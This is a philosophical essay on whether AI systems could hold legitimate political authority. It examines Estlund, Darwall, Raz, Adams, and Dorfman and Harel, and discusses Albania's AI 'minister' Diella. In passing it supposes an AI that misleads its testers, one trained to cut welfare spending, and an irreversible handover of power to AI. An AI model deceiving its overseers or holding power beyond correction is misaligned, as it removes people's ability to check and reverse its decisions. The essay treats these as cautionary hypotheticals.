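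One of the routes to AI rule that Adelstein finds most promising is to give AIs political rights. Since they could become so numerous, they would end up making almost every decision. This would rest on a different claim from the claim that AIs judge better. A being normally gets a vote because decisions affect its interests, so a foolish AI that could suffer would have as good a claim as a wise one, and a brilliant AI that felt nothing might have no claim at all. A majority of AI voters could also choose badly. One reader who commented on the essay at Forethought, where Adelstein was a visiting scholar, added that powerful people could create digital minds in large numbers to vote in their interests. (Whether an AI could belong to a political community in the first place matters to the view that those who govern must act in the name of a people.)

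Adelstein would like an early handover to be reversible through some legal process, like a constitutional convention. As long as humans could take power back that way, the AI would be in much the same position as the tribunal president's delegate. It would hold authority in its own right only once humans could no longer do so, and by then it would be too late to correct a mistake about the six conditions.

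### Being correct and being the boss

Estlund objects to rule by the wise by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Doctors' right to treat people comes mainly from consent, but most people have never consented to their government, so its authority would need another source.

As the example of the friend who invests well showed, being better at deciding isn't always enough. Estlund offers an account of what else is needed. On his view, nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He doesn't fully list what disqualifies a view, but craziness and viciousness do, so a racist's objection to equal citizenship doesn't count. Merely being wrong doesn't disqualify a view. Even if the Pope really does have access to God's will, an atheist who doubts it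 is neither crazy nor vicious, so the state may not coerce her on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

The Algocrat is in the same position as the Pope. A voter might distrust the company that trained it. She might also think, as another of Adelstein's readers did, that a being with no body and no risk of dying cannot be trusted with moral decisions. She could be wrong on both points and still be reasonable, and in that case even real wisdom would not justify the Algocrat's rule over her.

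Her doubts might not stay reasonable forever. If an AI had predicted the effects of its economic policies correctly for fifty years, someone who still denied that it understood economics would be hard to take seriously. Questions about what matters most are different, because no later event shows whether a society gave the right weight to liberty or to safety. Under Estlund's test, an AI might therefore qualify to set interest rates long before it qualified to decide the law on abortion. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter thinks that expertise can be a ground of political authority, but that accountability remains important because politics often raises complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. An AI might supply the expertise on some of those issues, which would weaken Peter's reason for insisting on accountability there.

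Estlund also objects to human epistocracy partly because it makes "invidious comparisons", ranking citizens by wisdom and giving power to those at the top. Rule by AI would not rank citizens against each other in this way, since none of them would have power. Some may find it more insulting to rank a machine above everyone, but that objection belongs to the view that humans should be governed only by humans. Estlund's deeper worry is about formally and permanently subjecting some people to the rule of others. An irreversible handover to AI would permanently subject every human, whereas people who lose one vote in a democracy may win the next.

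In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied to Estlund's question that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". But Estlund doesn't rely on numbers alone. He points out that if only fairness mattered, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent still has no right to open the cell, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict and partly because the verdict came from a proper procedure. Accuracy is therefore part of what gives a procedure its authority, but the procedure must also be one that people could accept.

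An election might supply that procedure. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that representative democracy, when it works well, already produces a kind of epistocracy that avoids the usual objections. If voters elected an AI for five years and could then remove it, they would not have put themselves permanently under anyone's rule. As with the farmers' water master, its better judgement would only be a reason to choose it. The voters would also need to choose well. According to *Authority and Expertise*, obeying an expert makes sense only if it doesn't leave people with problems very similar to the ones the expert was supposed to solve. Voters too badly informed to choose between two economic policies may be no better at choosing between two AIs.

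### Would the same test defeat democracy?

Mulligan thinks that Estlund's test proves too much. He is criticising Estlund's objection to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund says that education may improve political judgement, but that educated people might share some bias that cancels out the benefit, and a reasonable person could object to Mill's scheme on that ground. The objector needs no evidence of the bias and doesn't even have to say what it is.

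Mulligan replies that a reasonable person could also suspect the whole electorate of hidden bias. Crowds may be wise, but voters may share biases that cancel out their wisdom. There is evidence for such biases, including Caplan's surveys and separate studies suggesting that racism cost Barack Obama many votes in 2008. Mulligan proposes that an objection to one form of government fails if it would also rule out every plausible alternative. A vague suspicion of hidden bias therefore fails as an objection to government by educated voters, and it would also fail as an objection to government by an AI.

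Estlund anticipated something like this. He says that democracy must pass his test too, but that unequal voting needs more justification because it makes some people's subjection permanent. Mulligan answers that citizens are already subject to officials they did not elect, and that if authority is what needs justifying, the natural starting point is no government. The first point is weak, since elected politicians can change what officials are allowed to do. The second is better, but it doesn't make all governments equally hard to justify. If every step away from anarchy needs justification, giving all power to one ruler permanently needs more justification than giving each adult a vote.

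Mulligan is right that a suspicion without evidence shouldn't be enough to rule out a form of government. He proposes a stricter definition of a reasonable objection, but he doesn't supply one, and he says he has not shown epistocracy to be justified. A stricter definition would help an AI with a long public record, because its critics would have to point to actual failures. It would help much less if they could do so, for example by showing that the AI had misled the people who tested it.

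The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the expert/boss problem. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that a nutritionist may not force anyone to diet, and says that his case for epistocracy doesn't assume that experts are entitled to rule. According to Mulligan, Brennan claims that citizens have a right not to be ruled by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. If some future decisions were too hard for any human to make competently, this right might exclude every human ruler. But it would not follow that the AI had a right to rule, just as a passenger who objects to a drunk driver doesn't have to obey whoever in the car is sober.

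### Opaque rule and the duties of rulers

The objections so far would apply to a wise human as much as to a wise machine. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) raises a concern specific to algorithms. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information and so shape what people in the system can do. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand public decisions for those decisions to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens this legitimacy by reducing participation and understanding.

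Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. A human would shelve books together, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is a free shelf, which saves space and time. The workers know why the system exists, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher thinks this level of understanding would not be enough in government. If an algorithm picks people for a tax investigation, telling them that it picks likely tax evaders isn't enough. They should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, even if they can't follow every calculation. He sees three obstacles: secrecy laws protect many systems, people often can't tell why a machine-learning system produced a result, and algorithms interact in ways that hardly anyone could trace.

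Danaher's conclusion is moderate. He thinks that results as well as procedures count towards legitimacy, so we have to weigh a loss of understanding against better outcomes and perhaps less biased treatment. He also sets aside AIs that seize power and rule for their own ends. He was writing mainly about data-mining systems that gave no reasons. A modern language model can write out reasons for a ruling, though these, like a judge's, may not be what actually produced it.

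Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity does not by itself damage legitimacy. When a human government is opaque, the harm comes from officials failing in their obligations and violating the public's rights as a result. A minister who won't say why she cut your pension wrongs you because she owes you an explanation. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such constraints in the way officials are. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore apply to them with less force, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs new grounds for saying so.

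Suppose that the AI on the benefits tribunal orders a claimant to repay £2,000 and nobody can find out why. Even if the AI has no duties, and so has not failed in one, that doesn't make its order legitimate. A thunderstorm that ruins a harvest has not failed in a duty either, and nobody concludes that thunderstorms govern legitimately. The claimant wants to know why she must pay, and the fact that the AI can't owe her anything doesn't explain that.

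It is possible to have rights without duties, as a baby does when it owns a house. But the right to rule includes a power to put other people under duties, and when a baby's property calls for decisions that bind others, an adult has to make them on its behalf. A ruler must also be able to exceed its powers. A judge who orders something the law doesn't allow has done what she was not entitled to do, and that is part of what it means for her authority to have limits. It is hard to see how anything could hold limited authority if there were nothing it was bound not to do. Even Hobbes, whose sovereign promises the people nothing, thought the sovereign had duties to God.

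The claimant's right to an explanation might instead be a right against the people behind the system. Stone and Mittelstadt place the requirements of legitimacy on those who design, deploy or use automated systems. On that view, the officials wronged the claimant by giving the tribunal to an inexplicable AI, even if the AI itself did nothing wrong. Lazar offers another reply to Volkov. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that governing power must be of a kind that people can widely know about and challenge. If this is a condition on the power itself, it applies whether or not the holder has duties.

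Volkov's argument is therefore a weak defense of AI rulers. If an AI can't have duties, its opacity is not a failing, but it also seems to be the wrong kind of thing to have a right to rule, and its orders bind people only if some human or institution backs them. If it can have duties, it could owe the claimant an explanation, and refusing to give one would count against it just as it does against the minister.

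## The view that only an accountable person can give binding orders

The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that authority exists only between parties who can hold each other to account. On this view, being useful, however great the benefit, is never enough to give a commander authority. This would explain why a claimant seems to have no duty to obey the AI on the benefits tribunal if it can have no duties to her.

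### Demands and the standing to make them

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by showing him, with words or just a wince, that you are in pain. Pain is bad, so anyone who can relieve it has some reason to. You might instead demand that he move. This would give him a second-personal reason, which depends on your standing to make the demand. If he accepts that reason, he must also accept that you are entitled to complain if he doesn't move.

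Darwall contrasts this with someone who never treads on anyone's feet and lets nothing outweigh that rule, but denies that he answers to anybody for keeping it. This person can't consistently think of his rule as a moral obligation, because in Darwall's view an obligation is something that others may hold you to.

Practical authority has the same structure. Anna has it over Ben if her valid demands give him second-personal reasons to comply and he is responsible to her for complying. A demand is valid if it falls within the authority of whoever makes it, and Ben is responsible to Anna if she has the authority to make such demands of him. Darwall intends these definitions to be circular. He infers that no conclusion about authority follows unless one of the premises is already about who may demand what of whom. Even if the farmers' AI had a perfect record of setting quotas, that record alone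 would not show that any farmer owed it obedience.

### The expert who may not give orders

McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes Darwall's counterexample to Raz and examines Raz's reply. In the example, Darwall has good reason to save for his retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or others. He would save better if he followed a financial expert's directives, and it is not so important that he choose for himself. Raz's normal justification thesis therefore seems to give the expert authority over him. Yet if Darwall ignored her and bought a boat, he would be foolish without having failed in anything he owed her. McBride notes that the example has force even on Raz's own terms, because Raz says that exercising authority involves invoking a duty to obey.

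In 2010 Raz agreed that the expert has no authority, but he denied that she passes his test for authority. She knows which pension fund Darwall should choose, but once she tells him, he believes it too, and she no longer knows better than he does what he should do. On this view, an instruction that only reports an expert's opinion gives the listener knowledge, so authority is not needed.

McBride finds two assumptions in this reply. The first is that the normal justification thesis fails on any matter where both parties know equally well what to do once the instruction is given. The second is that nobody has authority over someone who could not know that the authority knows better. The first assumption depends on the second, because Darwall can learn from the expert which fund to choose only if he can tell that she is an expert. McBride does not say whether the reply succeeds.

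Raz's reply still allows for authority where an instruction coordinates people or fixes a vague boundary. For example, no expert can report which side of the road is the right one before a rule has settled it. Raz can therefore say that the foreign website only advises the farmer with a separate well on how much to pump. But his reply also implies that an AI's quotas for the shared aquifer would bind the farmers only to the extent that they need a single figure that everyone follows, not because the AI knows more about the water.

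The reply works less well for people whose problem isn't ignorance. Suppose Darwall already knows which fund to choose but keeps spending the money. He would still do better if he took the expert's word as an order, and the normal justification thesis requires only that he would. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss a simpler example of Darwall's, an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner already knows that he should get up, and the clock knows nothing, but treating the recording as an order helps him. So either the clock passes Raz's test, or the test requires superior knowledge, which its original wording does not mention.

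Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for thinking someone has authority. A shy man might benefit from treating everyone at a party as an old friend, but that wouldn't make them old friends. Similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't make that person one. Darwall accepts that an order excludes some of the reasons people would otherwise weigh, but he thinks it does so because people are accountable for complying.

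Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, doubts that obligation always needs someone with the standing to make a demand. Suppose a passer-by sees the man standing on your foot and could easily help. She seems to have an obligation to help because you are suffering. Darwall could reply that you are entitled to demand her help. But perhaps she must help because walking past would wrong you, and your right to demand help follows from that.

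This is a serious objection to Darwall's theory of morality, but it gives little support to the idea that an AI could rule legitimately. The passer-by's duty exists before anyone gives an order, whereas a ruler claims to create new duties. A theory of authority has to explain what enables a ruler to do that.

### Must the commander be answerable too?

Darwall defines authority so that the subordinate answers to the commander, but he does not include in the definition that the commander answers to anyone. His support for that comes from an example in which a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. The sergeant outranks the private, but by giving him an order instead of forcing him to the ground, she treats him as someone who can see for himself that he ought to obey and can blame himself if he doesn't. She must also distinguish between warning him of a detention she has the right to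 impose and threatening him with one she has no right to impose. Such a threat would violate his standing as a free and rational person. Darwall concludes that, despite their difference in rank, she must assume that they share a more basic authority to make claims on each other.

This can be developed into an argument that an AI commander must itself be answerable:

1. An order differs from a threat only if the commander could wrong the person it commands by going too far.
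2. Whoever can wrong people is answerable to them.
3. So something that could never be answerable could inform people or threaten them, but it could not give them orders.

The argument depends on Darwall's claim that the shared authority runs in both directions. The push-ups example alone shows only that the private must be able to hold himself responsible, and a machine might treat him as able to do so without having the same ability. Darwall needs the further claim that blame comes from a point of view that both parties can take up. If so, an AI that could not blame itself would have no standing to blame the private. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* makes a similar demand when it objects that a machine doing a bank employee's job could never change places with the loan applicant. Darwall, though, would require the AI to be able to make claims on people and answer theirs, not to want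 a loan.

Alternatively, the commander need only get its power from beings who are answerable. Darwall says that legal officials punish criminals in the name of the moral community and inherit their authority from it. On this view, the claimant must repay the £2,000 because a community of people who answer to one another has empowered the tribunal. The adjudicator need not be able to accept blame, as long as the claimant can complain to those who appointed it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives an example that fits this view, in which someone's will appoints an AI trained on that person's data as sole executor, with authority to settle family disputes over the inheritance. The paper argues that, for accountability, it matters whether the AI is a good executor, not whether it can intend or suffer.

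This second argument assumes that a community can pass on a standing to something that could never otherwise have had it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also holds that people confer standing, by asking each other for reasons and keeping track of everyone's commitments, but it denies that machines can have any. On its account, people assess a language model's outputs, and the model does not keep track of commitments itself. The paper presents this as a point about positions in a practice, not about capacities, but keeping track of commitments is itself a capacity. If a future AI held people to their commitments and let them hold it to its own, the paper would need another reason to exclude it.

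The premise is more plausible for issuing orders than for holding authority. A red light can bind drivers because a highways department installed it, but drivers answer to the department, not the light. If an AI that could not be held answerable issued the tribunal's rulings, the claimant would likewise be responsible to the community, and by Darwall's definition the community would have the authority. So on this view an AI could give binding orders without having authority in its own right. Somebody would also have to be able to correct the AI. Otherwise, the people who appointed it could apologise to the claimant but not put anything right.

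Darwall has considered one non-human commander that answers to nobody, the God on whose commands the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf based moral obligation. As Stern explains, Darwall objects to the idea that God alone has authority, because if God can rightly hold people responsible, they must have authority over themselves, and therefore over one another. This objection does not depend on God being non-human, so it would also apply to an AI that claimed to be the only source of valid demands, but not to one that accepted people's claims on it.

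Such an AI would need what Darwall calls second-personal competence, the ability to recognise a valid demand, act on it and hold oneself responsible for doing so. A dog lacks this, so it can't demand anything of its owner. Darwall allows the moral community to make demands on the dog's behalf, though Stern finds it implausible that people would then owe nothing to the dog itself. People could also make demands on an AI's behalf, but that would not qualify the AI to command anyone.

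### What Himma requires of an authority

Himma asks what makes something an authority at all, whether or not it has a moral right to rule. Even a wicked order can count as authoritative. According to Himma, an authoritative order must come from a "personal" and rationally competent being who claims a right to give it, the claim must rest on a system that the subjects at least go along with, and the threat of a penalty must back the order.

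"Personal" covers awareness of oneself and others and the ability to communicate. A being can be personal without being human or a person in the moral sense. A dog that plays fetch qualifies, although Himma does not count dogs as persons with a full right to life. The dog cannot give authoritative orders because it isn't rationally competent.

Himma offers three reasons why an authority must be personal. First, "authority" contains the word "author", and authors address an audience. Second, dictionaries define the relevant sense of "personal" as self-aware. Third, the function of authority is to tell others what to do, which plants, bacteria and boxes cannot do for one another. Only the third reason has much force, and it shows that an authority must be able to communicate, but not that whatever communicates must be aware of its own awareness. Himma adds that only self-aware beings respond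 to threats, but this would require self-awareness only of those who receive orders, not of those who give them. The dictionary definition doesn't establish that every authority must be personal, so Himma largely assumes that an authority must be self-aware.

The argument for rational competence is better. Someone with no intelligible aims, or no idea what others would have to do to achieve them, would give arbitrary and inconsistent orders that could not guide anyone. But the need for consistent guidance doesn't support Himma's further requirement that an authority have feelings about outcomes. An AI that always ranked a dry village above a flooded one, and chose its orders accordingly, could guide people through a flood whether or not it felt anything.

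Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that even full moral personhood does not require feeling. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is someone capable of a sense of justice and of a conception of what is worth pursuing in life. They think an AI without any experiences could in principle have both capacities, and would then be a "self-authenticating source of valid claims". (Darwall borrows a very similar phrase from Rawls to describe the equal authority of persons.) They don't think current systems have these capacities or that future ones will develop them spontaneously. They also expect a person to persist over time, so an AI that ran for only a few minutes might not qualify.

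If they are right, an artificial person might meet Darwall's requirements and still fail Himma's. But being a source of valid claims does not give someone authority over others, since every citizen is such a source and hardly any may order a stranger to repay £2,000.

### Adams on the standing to command

Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, asks what could justify someone in giving an order, as well as what could justify someone else in obeying it. Strangers sometimes walk up to smokers in the street and tell them to stop. They may be right about smoking, but smokers resent it, because a passing stranger has no standing to give the order. Commanders expect people to defer simply because they said so, and this leaves those people exposed to the commander's mistakes and bad motives. Adams therefore thinks that genuine authority has four conditions:

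- Duty: the subject already has a duty that is serious enough to override her right to decide for herself.
- Precedence: she is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commander than by following her own judgement.
- Acceptance: the commander understands and accepts the responsibility of command.
- Trustworthiness: the commander is competent and acts for the right reasons, to a degree that matches how vulnerable the subject becomes.

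Suppose you are hiking with a doctor, far from any phone signal, and you find badly injured strangers. You have a duty to help them, and the doctor knows how. If she accepts responsibility for what she tells you to do, she has authority over you until the strangers are safe. But if she mainly wants to study hiking injuries, you should check her instructions against your own judgement.

The duty condition explains why the financial expert has no authority, since Darwall has no duty to invest well. It can also explain why an employer has some authority, since employees take on a duty when they sign a contract. Adams presents it as a way to avoid a common worry about Raz's theory, that it would put people under the authority of personal trainers, cooking instructors and "reliable computers". But the condition excludes computers only where people have no duty that the computers could help them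 fulfil. The farmers have a duty not to take more than their share of the water, and the AI helps them fulfil it.

Its authority would therefore depend on whether people accepted it and whether it was trustworthy. The drum of numbered balls has no understanding of command. An AI tribunal might understand command very well and still be untrustworthy, like the doctor with the research project, if its makers had trained it to keep welfare spending down.

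For Darwall, others are responsible to those who have authority. Adams denies that the standing to demand obedience implies that anyone owes the commander obedience, and so does not require the farmers to be answerable to the AI. Adams instead asks the commander to take responsibility for what others do on its orders. It would not be enough for the AI to print "I accept responsibility" on every quota, because Adams thinks commanders must actually accept responsibility and not merely appear to.

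Accepting responsibility is easier to describe in the case of an institution. Adams says that a government can show it accepts responsibility through its constitution, public justifications and strong ways of holding it to account. An individual official need not be trustworthy if the system that delegates power to her is. The same rule could apply to an AI official, but its authority would then be delegated.

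An AI with authority in its own right would have to meet the conditions itself. Perhaps it could meet them as an institution does, through its design and the checks on it. If published rules and appeals can make a government responsible, it seems odd to require an AI with the same rules and appeals to have a conscience as well. One reply is that governments are staffed by people with consciences, who sometimes refuse to carry out a terrible order, and that the rules may work only because of them.

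### A theory with almost no conditions

Star and Delmas would drop most of these requirements. They agree with Raz about the alarm clock, which they compare to a life coach whom a man hires to improve his discipline. They think the coach's order to get out of bed at seven would bind the man. Other people could criticise him for ignoring it, though perhaps only for being imprudent, without blaming him.

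Darwall could say that the contract gives the coach this authority. A stranger who had secretly gathered equally accurate information about the man would have no authority over him, even if the advice was just as good. Star and Delmas reply that the man has good reason to trust the coach but not the stranger. If their explanation is right, an AI would not need a contract with the people it directs, but those people would need good evidence that it was reliable.

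Star goes further in a part of the paper that he wrote alone. He treats authority as the general problem of how directives from outside oneself can be justified, and he counts facts as directives if they give people reasons to act. Another person's pain, for example, is a directive to help. On this account a reliable alarm clock can have practical authority, so a reliable AI certainly can. But we can't use the account to determine whether anyone has a right to rule, because a stranger's broken leg has authority in the same sense. A claimant who refused to repay £2,000 might be acting against good reasons, but the theory wouldn't imply that she had disobeyed someone with a right to her obedience.

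### Which theories would admit a non-human person?

Suppose a judge from another planet had feelings, understood people's complaints and answered for mistakes. None of these theories would rule out the judge's authority merely because the judge was not human, although under each it would also depend on matters such as the judge's appointment or the duties of those who came before the court. The theories differ on whether an AI that did the same things without feeling anything could have authority.

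| Theory | What whoever gives the order must have | Could an AI without feelings qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwall, if the commander must be answerable | The ability to recognise valid demands, act on them and hold itself responsible | Possibly |
| Darwall, if others need only authorise the commander | A power conferred by beings who answer to one another | It could issue binding orders, but the authority would belong to them |
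| Himma | Awareness of itself and others, communication, rational competence and felt preferences | No |
| Adams | Competence, commitment to the right reasons, and understanding and acceptance of responsibility | Possibly |
| Star and Delmas | Reliability that people have good grounds to trust | Yes |

Darwall's own answer is hard to predict, because he describes feeling guilty as part of holding oneself responsible but also says that people express guilt by acknowledging a fault, apologising and making amends. An AI might do all three sincerely, in the sense that it would do them when nobody was watching and would act differently afterwards. Whether that would be enough depends on whether guilt matters for how it feels or for what it leads people to do.

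## The view that those who govern must act in the name of a people

*Reclaiming the Public*, by the legal scholars Dorfman and Harel, argues that no private body can legitimately exercise political power. In their theory, a boss acts on employees and a parent acts for a child, but a legitimate public institution acts in the name of the people it governs. When a man in Exodus asks who made Moses a prince and a judge over the others, they answer that a legitimate ruler must in reality be "us". Among the many private bodies that have exercised political power, they mention the East India Company, a British trading firm that once governed much of India. Even if its officials had been wise, honest and ready to answer for every mistake, Indians could have objected that the decisions were the Company's and not their own.

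An institution acts in people's name if its decisions reflect citizens' perspectives, or are at least consistent with them, and if citizens can regard those decisions as their own and take some responsibility for them. If a benefits tribunal wrongly orders a disabled claimant to repay £2,000, her neighbours aren't to blame, but they can't be as indifferent to the mistake as they might be to one by a foreign court.

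Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, conclude that decisions made by AI algorithms cannot count as public. They hold that public decisions must be transparent, open to challenge and open to participation (they call this last condition "particitability"). They think AI algorithms often fail these conditions, and that the source of the failure is "structural, rather than contingent or transitory". They accept that an AI could meet strict standards of loyalty and care, but competence and loyalty don't satisfy the conditions for a public decision. They also think that anyone who defends public institutions on grounds of loyalty and care must be ready to give them up when something else does better.

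*Introduction to the Special Issue* (Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell, 2024) summarises a related argument by Harel and Gadi Perl, who hold that an algorithm, not the public, is responsible for what the algorithm decides. An algorithm might decide better than a judge, but it could not tell people the reasons for its decision.

### How an official speaks for the state

Volokh (2026), a law professor who rejects the theory, reconstructs it in detail in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*. Much of the theory depends on a contrast between two ways of doing a job faithfully. Suppose a tribunal judge thinks disability payments are too generous. If she decides appeals by her own view of what is fair, she may do it conscientiously and well, but the decisions are hers. Dorfman and Harel call this fidelity by reason. If she puts her own view aside and applies the polity's, she shows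 fidelity by deference, and her decisions can count as the state's.

An official can't simply look up the polity's view. A statute may cover people who are "unable to work" without specifying whether that includes someone who can work two hours on a good day. This is why a private person can't become a public official just by resolving to think like the state. Officials have to work out a shared understanding of the public interest, in what the theory calls a community of practice. Politicians must also be able to guide that practice and change its rules, so that citizens, who have some influence over politicians, are indirectly involved in what officials decide.

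### An AI that defers to the public

A hypothetical AI judge has read the statute, the debates behind it and every past ruling. It interprets "unable to work" as the public understands the phrase, explains its rulings, listens to objections and follows any new law parliament passes.

An AI system would first have to act only in the public's name, not in its own or anyone else's. Training it to favour its developer's interests would disqualify it, just as a bribe would disqualify a human judge. But other AI systems might not have this fault.

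Deference could be easier for an AI than for a judge who mostly knows people like herself. To defer, the AI would have to apply the public's values even where it thought them mistaken. The morally reflective AIs that Adelstein wants to put in charge would not do this, since he values them partly because they would act on truths that most people reject. They would show fidelity by reason, and at best they would act for people. Dorfman and Harel leave some room for correction, because they allow that citizens can be wrong about which decisions follow from their fundamental values. An AI could tell the public that its prison policy conflicts with its belief in mercy, but the AI could not replace that belief with a better one.

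The need for a community of practice limits how many posts AI could fill. An AI that sat with human colleagues, argued over hard cases and sometimes changed its mind would seem to be taking part in such a community. If copies of one model held every seat on every tribunal, it would be harder to say that officials were working anything out together.

Parliament could give the AI judge political guidance by changing the law it applied, even if no minister could reverse its rulings. Human judges are in the same position. Volokh points out that juries, independent agencies and courts that develop the common law also take little political direction, and that Dorfman and Harel don't reject these institutions. If they relax the requirement of political guidance for a human court, they need a reason not to relax it for an AI. An AI that no legislature could redirect would clearly fail the requirement,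 so the requirement rules out an irreversible handover of authority.

The requirement of participation fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory, because Dorfman and Harel deny that democracy is strictly necessary. In their view, voting is valuable only if it brings decisions into line with what citizens think, and a law with only slim majority support can hardly count as the act of everyone else. An AI that closely matched citizens' outlook without elections might then be more public than a parliament. They could reply that participation includes public debate as well as voting, and that citizens left out of the debate can't regard the result as theirs. That seems right, but it makes their theory more democratic than they suggest.

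Harel and Perl's point about responsibility faces a dilemma. If the algorithm isn't an agent, it can't be responsible for the ruling, and responsibility must lie with whoever put it to use. If it is an agent, it is in the same position as a human judge, whose own decisions also count as the public's, so being a separate agent can't be enough to disqualify it. Their complaint that algorithms can't give reasons, like Danaher's worry about opacity, has much less force against an AI that can discuss a claimant's file with her.

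So the conclusion applies to AI systems that give no reasons and take no part in public argument, but not to every possible AI. For those systems, the problem may well be structural, so fixing a few bugs wouldn't solve it. But none of the conditions explicitly requires being human. Volokh advises critics of private prisons to imagine a clever advocate who writes each missing safeguard into the next contract. A clever engineer could similarly design an AI to meet each missing condition, although building one that truly defers to the public may be far harder than drafting a contract.

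Volokh also doubts that anyone can act in the name of a whole people. A friend who sincerely tries to buy you the present you would have chosen, he says, is still buying it for you. The problem is harder for a country, since its citizens want different presents. Dorfman and Harel answer that a government need only be representative enough across its decisions as a whole, and that people who disagree about policy may still agree on procedures. This is a sensible concession, but it also lowers the standard for AI. The political theorists Göran Duus-Otterström and Andrei Poama similarly argue that the case against private prisons counts just as much against public ones, as Duus-Otterström and Herlin-Karnell report.

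Dorfman and Harel could still insist that an AI can never be "us". That might mean that the people never authorised it to act for them, or that it isn't one of them. These are separate objections, because a lawyer you hire can act in your name without belonging to your family, while your brother can't sell your house unless you authorise him to.

### Whether a people can authorise an AI

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) tests the need for authorisation by imagining an AI called Landru. Landru collects the public's views through surveys and social media, and designs policies that nearly everyone agrees are better than the politicians' own. Politicians start to copy its proposals. When one of them later departs from its advice, the results are bad, and the public demands that this never happen again. A referendum then gives Landru control of all policy decisions.

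Landru responds to what people want and governs well, which are two standards that the philosopher Alexander Guerrero uses to defend lottocracy, a system in which randomly chosen citizens make the laws. Slater thinks something is still missing. He compares Landru to an assistant who orders new office furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, she would have no complaint, but she might still feel that her own involvement was lacking.

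Slater explains this in terms of autonomy, which he takes to include being responsible for the shape of one's own life. He thinks groups can have autonomy as well as individuals. A people that hands over every important decision gives up some of its autonomy, however good the decisions are. Since autonomy is a feature of a life over time, he thinks one referendum isn't enough and people need a continuing say, though he doesn't specify how often they must vote or on how much.

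Slater also argues that people can be responsible for a policy only if they understand at least something of what it involves and the reasons for it. If Landru were a black box, the public could not authorise its decisions. He therefore proposes an AI that can explain why it prefers one policy to another. Not everyone would need to follow the AI's explanation, because those who understood it could explain it to the rest. He suggests that the public could then vote on the AI's proposals, much as Irish voters decided a question on abortion that a citizens' assembly had set.

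Under that arrangement the AI would only draft laws, and the voters would make them. Electing an AI to an office would go further, because the AI would itself hold the powers of the office. Voters who disliked a ruling could not reverse it, though they could choose someone else at the next election. Slater counts voting for representatives as a form of authorisation, so his argument doesn't rule out electing an AI, but it does raise the question of what the voters would need to know.

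Voters could not know in advance every decision an AI would make, but they don't know this about human candidates either. Someone who votes for a new member of parliament relies on the candidate's party and promises, and on a lifetime's experience of how people behave. Voters have much less experience of AIs, so they would need other evidence, such as a record of past rulings, an account of the values the AI's makers had trained it to follow, and the name of whoever could change it. Suppose citizens elected an AI for five years and its developer replaced the model after six months. The new model might have the same name but handle disability benefits differently, and nobody would have voted for it. A valid election would therefore need rules about updates, as well as real alternatives and a way to remove the winner.

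If those conditions held, it is hard to see why the election would be invalid just because the winner was an AI. A foolish choice can still be valid, but only if the winner is capable of holding the office. A town that elected a statue as mayor would have no mayor. An elected AI would therefore still need whatever capacities authority requires.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. The state's information agency had first created it as a chatbot, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). Rama's government presented it as a way to fight corruption in public contracts. Channels TV reported that the mayor of Tirana, the capital, was in detention on suspicion of corruption over such contracts,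 which helps explain the appeal.

Although Diella was called a minister, the presidential decree of 12 September had no line appointing it to the cabinet, according to the German broadcaster DW. The decree's second article, which AI World quotes, made the prime minister, Rama, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal responsibility for the system lay with him.

The constitution would probably have prevented a real appointment of an AI minister. DW reads Article 100 as requiring every member of the cabinet to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister had no basis in the constitution.

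On 18 September an avatar in traditional Albanian dress appeared on the screens in parliament and answered the critics in a synthetic voice. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes it as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", and DW quotes it as saying, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." This is a poor legal argument. A constitution can require ministers to be natural persons without mentioning flesh, and the absence of such a rule would not make anyone a minister.

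If DW's reading is right, Albanian law requires ministers to be human. But the other qualities DW lists, such as being able to deliberate and bear responsibility, are ones that would matter on the proxy reading. A constitution can also be amended, so the rule determines who may be a minister in Albania now but doesn't settle whether an AI could ever have a right to govern.

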